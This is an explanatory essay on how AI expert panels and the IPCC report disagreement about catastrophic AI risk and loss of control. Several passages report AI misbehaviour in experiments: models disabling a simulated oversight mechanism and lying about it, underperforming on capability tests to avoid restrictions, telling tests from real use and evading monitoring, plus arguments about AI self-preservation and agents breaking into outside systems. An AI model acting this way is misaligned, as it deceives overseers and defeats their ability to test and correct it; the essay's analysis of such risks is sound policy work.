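# How government expert panels handle deep disagreement about catastrophic AI risk

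## The panels and what their experts disagree about

An expert panel is a group of specialists that a government or intergovernmental body appoints to assess evidence. Governments have consulted such panels on climate change and drugs for decades, and since 2023 they have set up several on artificial intelligence (AI). A minister who asks whether AI could escape human control will get conflicting answers from leading experts. One winner of computing's highest prize says AI may threaten humanity's existence, and another, who shared the prize with him, says that fear is nonsense. The United Nations said in July 2026 that governments were making consequential decisions on AI under great uncertainty, with evidence that changes quickly and often conflicts.

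Two terms recur throughout the dispute. *Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and separates an active form, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they stop exercising control. Most of the argument concerns the active form. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. The terms overlap only in part. A terrorist could cause a catastrophe with an AI system that followed his instructions exactly, and loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity.

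### Four panels

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research now in its second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The UN General Assembly created a standing panel in 2025, and that panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published a preliminary report in July 2026.

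The European Union's panel has a narrower job, which is to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), its 60 members advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. They can also issue "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. (In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Bengio and his co-writers use the same phrase for the effects of widespread use, such as job losses.)

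California's working group was temporary. Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded the following June with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

| Panel | Who commissioned it | Members | What it publishes | Rule on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
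| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Over 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies | A recurring report (2025, 2026) | Reviewers comment; the chair and writing team decide the content |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly | 40 | An annual report and thematic briefs | Mandate to document consensus and disagreements; members affirm "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point |
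| EU scientific panel | European Commission, under the AI Act | 60 | Advice and qualified alerts | Members recommend a chair by simple majority; the Commission's announcement contains no rule for divided advice |
| California working group | Governor Newsom | 3 co-leads, 23 authors in all | One report, June 2025 | The co-leads invited comments on a draft and summarised the criticism in a closing chapter |

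These bodies are less independent of one another than the table suggests. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and reviewed the California draft. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Bommasani and colleagues based their summary of AI's capabilities and risks directly on the first Safety Report. A minister who finds the same judgement in three reports should count it as fewer than three independent judgements.

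The panels also differ in whom they admit. Each member of the EU panel must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The UN panel appears to have no such bar, since the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

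### Who holds what

Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. They have since come to disagree about where it will lead.

Bengio's argument is that nobody can yet rule disaster out, which does not depend on a high estimate of its probability. "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt," he said at the launch of the UN report in July 2026, as GDN Online reported. He added that AI systems show growing signs of deceptive behaviour. In February 2026 he had concluded that governments and businesses should "prepare for all the plausible scenarios".

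Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, argued at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that any sufficiently clever system with a task will acquire two further aims, to stay in operation and to gain more control, because both help with almost any task. He doubts that people could restrain such a system by force once it was cleverer than they were.

LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, called talk of an existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024. He has argued for years that language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack a working picture of the physical world and cannot plan, so they will not reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He expects other designs to reach that level eventually. In his view, engineers would build those machines to pursue only the objectives that people set, within limits fixed in the design, and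 the machines would not develop a wish to dominate on their own, any more than other tools do.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI, like electricity and the internet, will be transformative but slow to spread. They expect the larger effects to take decades because firms and public services have to reorganise around it. They regard catastrophe from a system with wrong goals as speculative, and point out that a system would have to prove itself in low-stakes work before anyone gave it consequential powers.

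The two sceptical positions rest on different claims. LeCun's depends on what engineers will build, while Narayanan and Kapoor's depends on how organisations adopt it, so either could be wrong even if the other is right. Experts from opposing camps also worked on the same report. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Kapoor was one of its writers. LeCun was neither a writer nor a senior adviser.

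### Four points at issue

Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement over loss of control to differing views about what future systems will be able to do, how likely they are to use those capabilities harmfully, and the settings in which people will deploy them. For a government, it helps to divide the question of deployment into whether oversight will remain effective and whether institutions will react in time.

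Experts have more measurements of capability growth than of the other subjects they disagree about. The 2026 Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) went beyond their tests and broke into outside systems. At that point, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The length of task they could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was citing a doubling time of four to seven months, which would soon bring tasks of days or weeks within reach. Few people dispute these measurements, but experts disagree about how far to extrapolate the trend and how well test scores reflect useful work.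 The Safety Report itself warns of an "evaluation gap" between the two.

Whether systems acquire goals of their own is harder to measure. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place, because it had competently learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, language models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Someone who shares Hinton's view will see the beginnings of an instinct for self-preservation in the second result. A sceptic will reply that the instructions practically invited the behaviour. LeCun could accept both results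 without changing his view, since he expects a different design to replace language models.

Oversight might still catch a system with bad goals if tests reveal them, but leading models can often tell a test from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities after experimenters told them that a high score would bring restrictions. When developers penalise such behaviour in training, a model may learn to evade monitoring instead. Narayanan and Kapoor favour limits on what a system is allowed to access. The Safety Report agrees that much depends on access, since an agent that can use cloud servers has opportunities to cause harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks. It is less confident that firms will keep these limits when competitors drop theirs.

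The worried experts point out that the best AI systems improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. The UN panel adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up. The best reply is that adoption is slow, so if hospitals, banks and power companies take decades to hand over important work to AI, regulators also have decades to act. This reply is weakest for the systems that AI companies use inside their own laboratories, which are often more capable than anything on sale and can matter without spreading through the economy.

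Severe loss of control requires the pessimistic answer to be right on several of these points at once. Modest disagreements on each point therefore multiply, which partly explains why estimates of its probability can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A panel can know what its experts disagree about without knowing what kind of disagreement it is. The kind matters because evidence can settle some disagreements but does little to resolve others.

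Some disagreements are about facts, such as whether a present-day model can copy itself to new hardware and keep running. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two models of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on the component tasks. Both did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the rest. Bengio and colleagues concluded that models could not yet reliably complete key steps, such as passing an identity check to rent cloud servers. A newer model may do better, and experts who disagree about that can run the test again.

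Experts also disagree about what weak evidence supports. Bommasani and colleagues describe experts who look at the same partial evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of control. Some conclude that such dangers are decades away, and others that harm to society at large could come within months. They disagree about how a model's skill at, say, scientific reasoning would lead to real-world harm, not about any single measurement, and more data of the same kind may not change either side's view.

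Experts also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. The California report advises policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. Anyone who adopts this test wants proof of added danger before acting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will keep to their instructions, and a reader who takes such guarantees as the standard wants proof of safety. People who apply different standards may agree on every experimental result and still recommend opposite policies, because the choice of standard depends on which mistake a society would rather make. Scientists have no special authority over that choice, but they can say which standard they have used.

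Finally, people sometimes disagree only about the meaning of terms. In the California report, loss of control covers models that "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". An unsupervised program that deletes a company's files would qualify, but it would fall well short of the Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. One expert can therefore tell a minister that loss of control already happens, and another can say it is implausible, without the two contradicting each other. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to remove, and a panel that doesn't define its terms may report a scientific controversy where there is none.

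### The evidence dilemma

These disagreements would matter less if governments could wait. The Safety Report uses the term *evidence dilemma* for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. The UN panel uses the same term. Acting early can entrench ineffective or harmful rules, while waiting can leave a society unprepared. A sudden jump in capability might also make some remedies impossible.

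Governments can adopt some measures without resolving the experts' disagreement. Bommasani and colleagues favour policies that produce evidence, such as disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which are worth having whoever turns out to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue for resilience, meaning defences that help against many possible failures. A government that adopted either approach would still have to work out what to do about a system that a company wants to release next month.

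Panels face the same dilemma. A panel that stays silent until its members agree has in effect chosen to wait, and officials may take its silence to mean there is nothing to worry about.

Climate science, the usual model for international scientific advice, faced a milder version of this problem. Its experts also disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but they share a common theory. The physics of how the gas traps heat dates from the nineteenth century, thermometer records go back about as far, and ice cores extend the record by hundreds of thousands of years. Modellers can test their models against what happened in the past.

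AI researchers have little of this. No accepted theory connects a model's training to its later behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge and cannot give robust, quantified assurance that harmful ones will not. The historical record is short (ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022) and contains no case of severe, irreversible loss of control, so no one can calculate a frequency. Companies keep much of the relevant data to themselves. A language model, unlike the atmosphere, can also behave differently when someone is measuring it.

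The California Report on Frontier AI Policy compares AI policy with medicine, where randomised trials set the standard, and concludes that AI policy has to admit other evidence, including simulations, historical cases and reasoned prediction. It observes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. The point is fair, but people could make that prediction with confidence because they understood the physics, and AI has no equivalent theory.

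### Five ways to report a divided panel

Panels in several fields have advised governments despite disagreement among their members, and they have used five ways of reporting. A panel can publish a *consensus report*, which contains only what all its members are willing to accept. It can use *disagreement reporting*, which states which views experts hold and why. It can put numbers on the disagreement, through *expert elicitation* (a structured way to collect experts' judgements, usually as probabilities) or through *calibrated language*, in which words such as "likely" stand for stated ranges of probability. It can look for the *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change people's views on the larger dispute. Or it can hold a vote and publish the report with a *signed dissent*, in which named members or agencies reject part of it.

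## One agreed text: the climate panel's method and its record

People who call for an international scientific panel on AI often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Its members are countries, and the scientists who write its reports are unpaid volunteers. They assess published research and do no new research for the panel. Its three Working Groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Few bodies have spent so long getting both experts and governments to agree on one text, so its record is a good test of the consensus report as a method.

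### The case for a single text

The simplest argument for a single text is that it is hard to quote selectively. When a panel publishes one range for sea level, a minister has to accept it or dispute it openly, whereas if it published four opinions he could choose the one that suits his budget and truthfully call it expert advice. Kevin Rudd, then Australia's prime minister, relied on this in a November 2009 speech, when he invoked the conclusion of 4,000 scientists and called it dishonest to present their consensus as an unfolding debate. The geographer Mike Hulme quotes the speech in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* to show how politicians use the panel's agreement in argument.

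Requiring agreement also filters out opinions that fail to persuade colleagues from other disciplines, such as those resting on a favourite model or one odd set of data. It also removes unusual opinions that happen to be right. John Houghton, who co-chaired the physical-science group, admitted in the foreword to its 1990 report that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions. He still called the report an authoritative statement of what the world's climate scientists thought.

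The climate panel also offers a political argument for agreeing on one text. Government delegates approve the panel's summaries sentence by sentence, so a government that later disputes a finding has to contradict its own delegation. The panel's record gives this argument some support. Even Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), who criticize the panel's method in *The Limits of Consensus*, credit the 1990 report with helping to start negotiations on the UN climate convention and the second report with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol.

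A consensus can be useful in all these ways and still be wrong. Hulme cites a test by the philosopher Boaz Miller, who treats agreement as a mark of knowledge only if the people who agree share standards of evidence, if separate lines of evidence converge, and if the group is socially diverse. Research on whether people have warmed the planet comes close to passing, since temperature records, ice cores and basic physics all support the same conclusion. Research on loss of control doesn't come close, because the experts lack common standards, as their disagreement about who bears the burden of proof shows, and have few independent lines of evidence that could converge. If an AI panel were unanimous on the question now, readers would have good reason to ask how it reached agreement.

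### From outline to approved summary

Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, experts first draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting. Governments then decide in a plenary session whether to go ahead, and settle the scope, schedule and budget.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Each Working Group's elected bureau chooses among them and must aim for a range of scientific views as well as a balance of regions, of men and women, and of newcomers and veterans. For the physical-science volume of 2013, Hicks and Ward count 259 lead authors and review editors from 39 countries, and over 600 other contributors.

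The lead authors write a first draft from the published literature. They must identify "disparate views" with significant scientific or technical support and give the arguments for them. Outside experts review this draft, normally for eight weeks. A second draft goes to governments as well as experts for at least another eight weeks, and each government returns a single set of comments. Two to four review editors oversee each chapter, and none of them may have written or reviewed it. The IPCC (2024) makes them responsible for ensuring that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies. Once the report is final, the panel puts the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website, where anyone can look up what the authors rejected and why.

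Governments *accept* the chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed every line. The authors remain responsible for the content. The short *Summary for Policymakers* needs *approval*, which means delegates go through it line by line and consult the coordinating lead authors on whether the wording still fits the chapters. For the 2013 physical-science report, they met in Stockholm for four days. Once a Working Group has approved its summary, the full panel can accept it and note disagreements but cannot change it.

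Approval certifies that the summary is consistent with the chapters. This protects readers from false additions better than from omissions, because delegates can delete an unwelcome sentence without making the summary inconsistent with the chapters.

### When a government objects

The IPCC's governing principles (2013) commit its members to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus". If they fail to agree on a report, the dissenting governments explain their views and can ask the panel to record them. The panel records scientific differences in the report itself and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the session.

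*Aspiring to consensus*, by the panel's chair, Jim Skea (2025), gives examples. The 2007 summary on cutting emissions included the statement that, at a certain carbon price, nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 16% in 2005. A footnote records that Austria could not agree. In another footnote, Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of using forests to limit warming, and cited a page of the underlying report according to which those costs rise significantly once other possible uses of the land are counted. Tuvalu's note is more useful because it gives the reason and the page where readers can check it.

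Hulme notes that governments rarely use their right to a formal minority statement. Delegates often add a footnote explaining the disputed term instead. A footnote in a recent report defines "unabated" fossil fuels by giving examples of abatement, such as capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide.

Governments can also approve a text while distancing themselves from it. When the panel finished its 2018 report on warming of 1.5 °C, Saudi Arabia made its acceptance conditional on recording its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' climate pledges, which it considered outside the report's mandate. The United States declared that neither its acceptance of the report nor its approval of the summary implied endorsement of the findings. These statements weaken the claim that approval binds governments, but they do not refute it. The United States did not call any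 finding false in its statement, and a delegation that later did so would still have to explain why it had approved the sentence.

Reaching consensus is also slow. The panel advertised its 2007 assessment as six years' work. By May 2025, Skea reports, governments had spent three plenary sessions without agreeing on a schedule for the next assessment. They failed again later that year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on environmental talks. Many governments wanted the main reports finished in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine drafts.

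Such delays do less harm in climate science than in AI. In July 2026, the UN's AI panel cited estimates of how fast the length of task that AI agents can complete is growing. At the slower rate, a doubling every seven months, that length would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

### Confidence and likelihood

Authors find it easier to agree on a sentence if it can include a degree of certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a calibrated language for doing this, with separate scales for confidence and likelihood.

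*Confidence* expresses how well founded a finding is, and it is not a probability. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, in which confidence increases from limited evidence and low agreement to robust evidence and high agreement. Authors express confidence in five levels, from very low to very high, and they have some discretion because the grid does not tie each cell to one level.

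*Likelihood* is a probability, and each term has a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", and their boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. Readers often take the terms to mean something milder than their definitions in the table. Authors should use a likelihood term only where their confidence is high or very high, and should never write "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know.

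The panel's latest assessment found that warming would likely exceed 1.5 °C this century if emissions matched the climate pledges countries had announced before the 2021 climate conference. This finding shows how the scales work together. An author team would rate the evidence as robust, because several modelling groups have studied the question, the physics is well understood and the planet has already warmed by more than 1 °C. The groups' results point the same way, so agreement is high and the team may give a probability. Suppose that about 80% of the model runs pass 1.5 °C and the team sees no reason to adjust that figure. The right term is then "likely", because 80% is above 66% but below the 90% needed for "very likely". The team need not state its confidence as well, since a likelihood term already implies high confidence. It must state the condition that countries emit what they pledged,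 and judge separately whether they will. Finally, it writes a "traceable account" in the chapter so that readers can follow each judgement.

The published summary does say "likely". It gives no probability for a neighbouring finding, that money for climate action is still moving too slowly to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement, and uses "high confidence" instead. The system can also produce sentences that are very hard to read. Skea's example is a warning from the previous assessment that countries' pledges did not match cost-effective paths that were "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2 °C.

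### "AI systems will escape human control by 2040"

If an AI panel used the same method on this claim, its members would first have to decide what counts as an escape. The claim is nearly certain under the California report's loose definition of loss of control, but much bolder and much harder to assess under the International AI Safety Report's strict one.

If the panel took the bolder version, it would next rate the evidence. It has some laboratory experiments, measurements of growing capability and theoretical arguments, but no past cases and no accepted theory that connects this evidence to the outcome. The evidence therefore seems "limited", and agreement is low. For this combination, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to give the two ratings and no level of confidence, so the panel would publish "AI systems will escape human control by 2040 (limited evidence, low agreement)."

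The opposite claim, "AI systems will remain under human control until 2040 (limited evidence, low agreement)," would be just as correct. A minister who read either sentence could not tell whether the experts' estimates cluster near 1% or near 50%. "Low agreement" can also describe either a panel split evenly between two views or one spread across the whole range of opinion. Nor does it show whether the experts disagree about how to interpret an experiment or about what standard of proof to apply.

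The panel cannot use the likelihood scale, because it lacks the high confidence that the scale requires. The guidance allows authors to derive probabilities from a formal survey of experts. But if the answers run from far below 1% to well above 50%, their average would be a precise figure that few of the experts agree with.

The guidance has better advice for such cases, in passages that get less attention than the scales. Where scientists understand a process poorly, authors should explain the factors that govern it and the indicators to watch. Where one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately, which Mastrandrea and colleagues think especially suitable for outcomes with grave consequences. An AI panel could follow this advice by breaking the claim into parts, which would at least show a minister where the doubt lies. It might assign high confidence to the finding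 that leading models can often tell a test from real use. It might report medium agreement and limited evidence that present methods of oversight would fail against a system far more capable than its overseers. It would still report low agreement and limited evidence on whether anyone will build a system that is so capable and also has conflicting goals by 2040.

Climate scientists describe several paths that carbon dioxide emissions might take and estimate the warming on each, rather than forecasting how much people will emit. An AI panel could write comparable scenarios for how much autonomy companies give their systems, but it would have no equivalent of the physics used to estimate warming from emissions.

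### The ice missing from the 2007 range

Critics of consensus say it trims extreme outcomes, which matter most in a catastrophe. Their main example is the West Antarctic ice sheet, which contains enough ice to raise global sea levels by about five metres.

An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when its glaciers flow faster into the sea. In the early 2000s, scientists could calculate melting reasonably well, but their models of the flow were poor. In early 2002, a large section of Larsen B, an ice shelf floating off the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up within five weeks. The glaciers behind it sped up, apparently because the shelf had been holding them back. Oppenheimer and colleagues pointed out that the ice-sheet models captured neither the breakup nor the faster flow.

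The panel therefore knew when it wrote its 2007 report that its models were missing something. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes four options it had. It could have used the models anyway, with caveats, estimated the ice loss by several simpler methods and printed all the results, or presented its total as a probable lower bound. It chose the fourth option, which was to project the changes it could calculate and add a small amount on the assumption that the ice would go on flowing much as it had recently. The changes it could calculate were the expansion of warming seawater and the melting of mountain glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces. This gave a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The panel wrote that there was "no consensus" on the long-term future of Antarctica.

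In Brysse and colleagues' account, the authors left the number out partly because the evidence was weak, and not only because they could not agree, as is usually said. The models were weak, and research on alternative methods was only just appearing and had not yet passed peer review. Several authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible with what they had. A panel that took votes or printed dissents would have had the same gap in its evidence, though it might have shown the gap more clearly.

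Oppenheimer and colleagues objected mainly to the effect on readers. The 2001 report had given a range of 0.09 to 0.88 metres. The new range was narrower and its top was lower, so a planner who compared the two would conclude that scientists now knew more and that the danger was smaller. Events in Antarctica had suggested the opposite. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that policymakers fix on the numbers in a summary, where caveats from the chapters are often cryptic or missing. They wanted the panel to explore uncertainty fully and make more use of expert elicitation. They also proposed shorter reports on special dangers, perhaps by competing teams.

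Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group that wrote the report, and her colleagues called several of these statements misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to the summary's warnings that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow and that its upper values were not upper bounds. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008), distinguishing figures in a prominent table from qualifications in the prose around it. Both sides agreed on what the summary contained, so their dispute was less about ice than about whether a sentence of warning can correct the impression a number gives readers.

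Other assessments soon went higher. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, listed four that put a rise of more than a metre by 2100 within the bounds of possibility, along with several peer-reviewed papers. The panel itself changed its approach in its 2021 report:

| Report | Rise by about 2100, from lowest to highest emissions | Rapid loss of polar ice |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Summary estimates West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100 |
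| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Outside the range, with a warning in the text |
| 2021 | 0.28–1.01 m ("likely" ranges) | A separate case, in which the rise approaches 2 m |

The baselines differ slightly, but not by enough to explain the change. Under the highest emissions, the top of the 2007 range was 0.59 metres, which is below the bottom of the 2021 range, 0.63 metres. Besides its likely ranges, the 2021 report described a low-likelihood, high-impact case in which the ice sheets become unstable. It said that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 and five metres by 2150 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and it gave this low confidence.

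Governments approved that summary line by line, as they had the one in 2007. So a panel that works by consensus can publish an extreme case. Its members need to agree only that they cannot rule it out, which is much easier than agreeing on how likely it is. Yoshua Bengio's argument about AI has the same form, and a sceptic who thinks disaster very unlikely could sign a statement that it cannot be ruled out without giving up that view. But the climate panel took fourteen years to move from its 2007 treatment of the extreme case to the later one.

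### Erring on the side of least drama

One omission does not prove a bias, but Brysse and colleagues looked for a pattern. They collected earlier studies that compared the panel's projections with what later happened, and between 2008 and 2011 they interviewed scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and on West Antarctica.

In the comparisons, the panel's projections were mostly about right or too low. The 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the 2007 report's model simulations. None of the panel's projections included the carbon that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

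Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists prize restraint and so demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Public criticism reinforces the habit. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said that it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the interviewers that in recent climate assessments the scientists' own best guesses had often been worse than the published ones. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who thought the panel too cautious about sea level, had already warned that "scientific reticence"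 could "lock in future disasters".

The evidence for a general bias is weaker than the evidence for the single case. The comparisons cover a small share of all climate projections, and some of them draw on the same measurements. One exception is the panel's first report, in 1990, which projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred. On hurricanes, the panel was slightly more alarming than a separate group of experts. Michael Oppenheimer, the lead author of the 2007 critique, also co-wrote this study, so the two are not independent. The climate researcher Alexis Berg, who reviewed a newspaper article on the subject for Science Feedback, argued that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

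The panel has also erred by overstating a risk. Its 2007 volume on the effects of climate change included an almost unsupported claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In January 2010 the panel's leaders expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. Neither the reviewers nor the governments had stopped the claim.

Even if the bias is real, consensus may not be its main cause. Brysse and colleagues trace it to the values of individual scientists and suggest, more tentatively, that it grows stronger in groups. If they are right about individuals, a panel that abandoned consensus and surveyed its members separately would still get cautious answers. AI may also differ from climate science, because some of its most prominent researchers publicly warn of disaster, and pressure from colleagues could lead them to either understate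 or overstate the risk.

### Reform, and an objection to the aim itself

Defenders of the panel reply that it learned from these episodes. After the glacier error, it asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review its methods. The review led to a procedure for correcting errors, a policy on conflicts of interest and changes in governance and communication. In November 2011, the IPCC (2011) adopted revised procedures for preparing and reviewing its reports.

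The guidance on uncertainty dates from the same period and deals with several of the critics' complaints. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each member write down their own estimate before the discussion starts. They also encourage authors to report on the "tails", the improbable outcomes at either end of a range, because these can do the most damage. An AI panel could copy both practices with very little effort, whatever form of report it chose.

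The defenders' other reply is that the central finding has held up. In 1990 the panel was certain only that a natural greenhouse effect exists and that human emissions were adding to it. In 1995 it found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". By 2007 it had very high confidence that human activity had warmed the planet, and in 2021 it called this "unequivocal". The panel never had to weaken its conclusion along the way. A critic can see the same sequence as a sign that such a body moves slowly, but on this question its caution did not lead readers to a false conclusion.

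Consensus worked well for the warming trend, where independent evidence kept accumulating, but badly for the ice sheet, where the models were poor and the worst case mattered most. Loss of control over AI looks much more like the ice sheet problem.

The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore reject the aim of consensus as well as its results. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), they argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity does harm because members who believe their authority depends on it have a motive to settle early and conceal their remaining disagreements. They argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others cannot simply dismiss improves that deliberation. They propose that members jointly accept a conclusion as the group's position, even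 if some personally believe something else, and report openly how far they agree. In 2007, the climate panel might have offered 0.18 to 0.59 metres as its figure for sea-level rise from the processes it could model, and reported how many of its members expected a larger rise.

Opponents of climate policy could have seized on any minority view the panel recorded. Hulme observes that many of the panel's critics treat a single dissenting position as enough to discredit it, and that they share with its defenders the assumption that proper science ends in unanimous agreement. A panel that bases its authority on unanimity lets any dissenter damage it, whereas courts and parliaments decide by majority and people still accept their decisions. The risk is smaller for an AI panel, because it has no reputation for unanimity to protect and any minister who follows the news already knows that Hinton and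 LeCun disagree.

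## The UN panel on AI: publishing what members broadly agree on

Of the AI panels, the UN's comes closest to the climate panel's practice of publishing a single text, but governments do not approve the wording and members do not have to accept every sentence.

### A mandate to record agreement and disagreement

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. It appoints the 40 members for three years, from all five of the UN's regional groups. They serve as individuals, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, describes the mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements while remaining "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Members may tell governments that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous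 systems, but not whether to license those systems. That decision belongs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum of all member states that the UN scheduled to open in Geneva a few days after the report came out.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, defended this division of labour at a United Nations briefing on 1 July. He said that facts and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He gave the example of political wrangling over the climate panel's summaries.

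The members did not always keep to the rule. They end their discussion of AI agents with a policy recommendation, calling for liability and oversight rules to ensure that society does not build or deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". The recommendation is strict because they also write that nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will follow its instructions.

The resolution also limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. Its members therefore leave out autonomous weapons, any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military, and the risk of an army losing control of its own AI systems.

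### How much agreement a finding needed

The members first met in March 2026. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and Ressa said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "not unanimous".

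Ressa described a stricter threshold at the briefing. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, they "build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

If Ressa's account is exact, any member could have kept a finding out, and all 40 members support every sentence. If the disclaimer is right, the report may include findings that some members rejected, and readers cannot tell which findings those are or how many members objected. It is safer to rely on the disclaimer, because it is the panel's formal statement and Ressa was summing up for journalists.

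Neither account explains how the panel settles a dispute. The report describes the panel's meetings but gives no test for "broad" and mentions no vote. The panel began without a rule for settling disputes, and Tony Oweke explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the rules of procedure to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

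Ressa's image of a floor also implies that the views left out were more alarming than those included. Some probably were, but a group that moves towards the centre drops opinions at both ends, and a member who thinks the danger is exaggerated may feel that the text already goes too far. A minister who takes the image literally will conclude that the scientists privately fear something worse, but the report contains no evidence either way.

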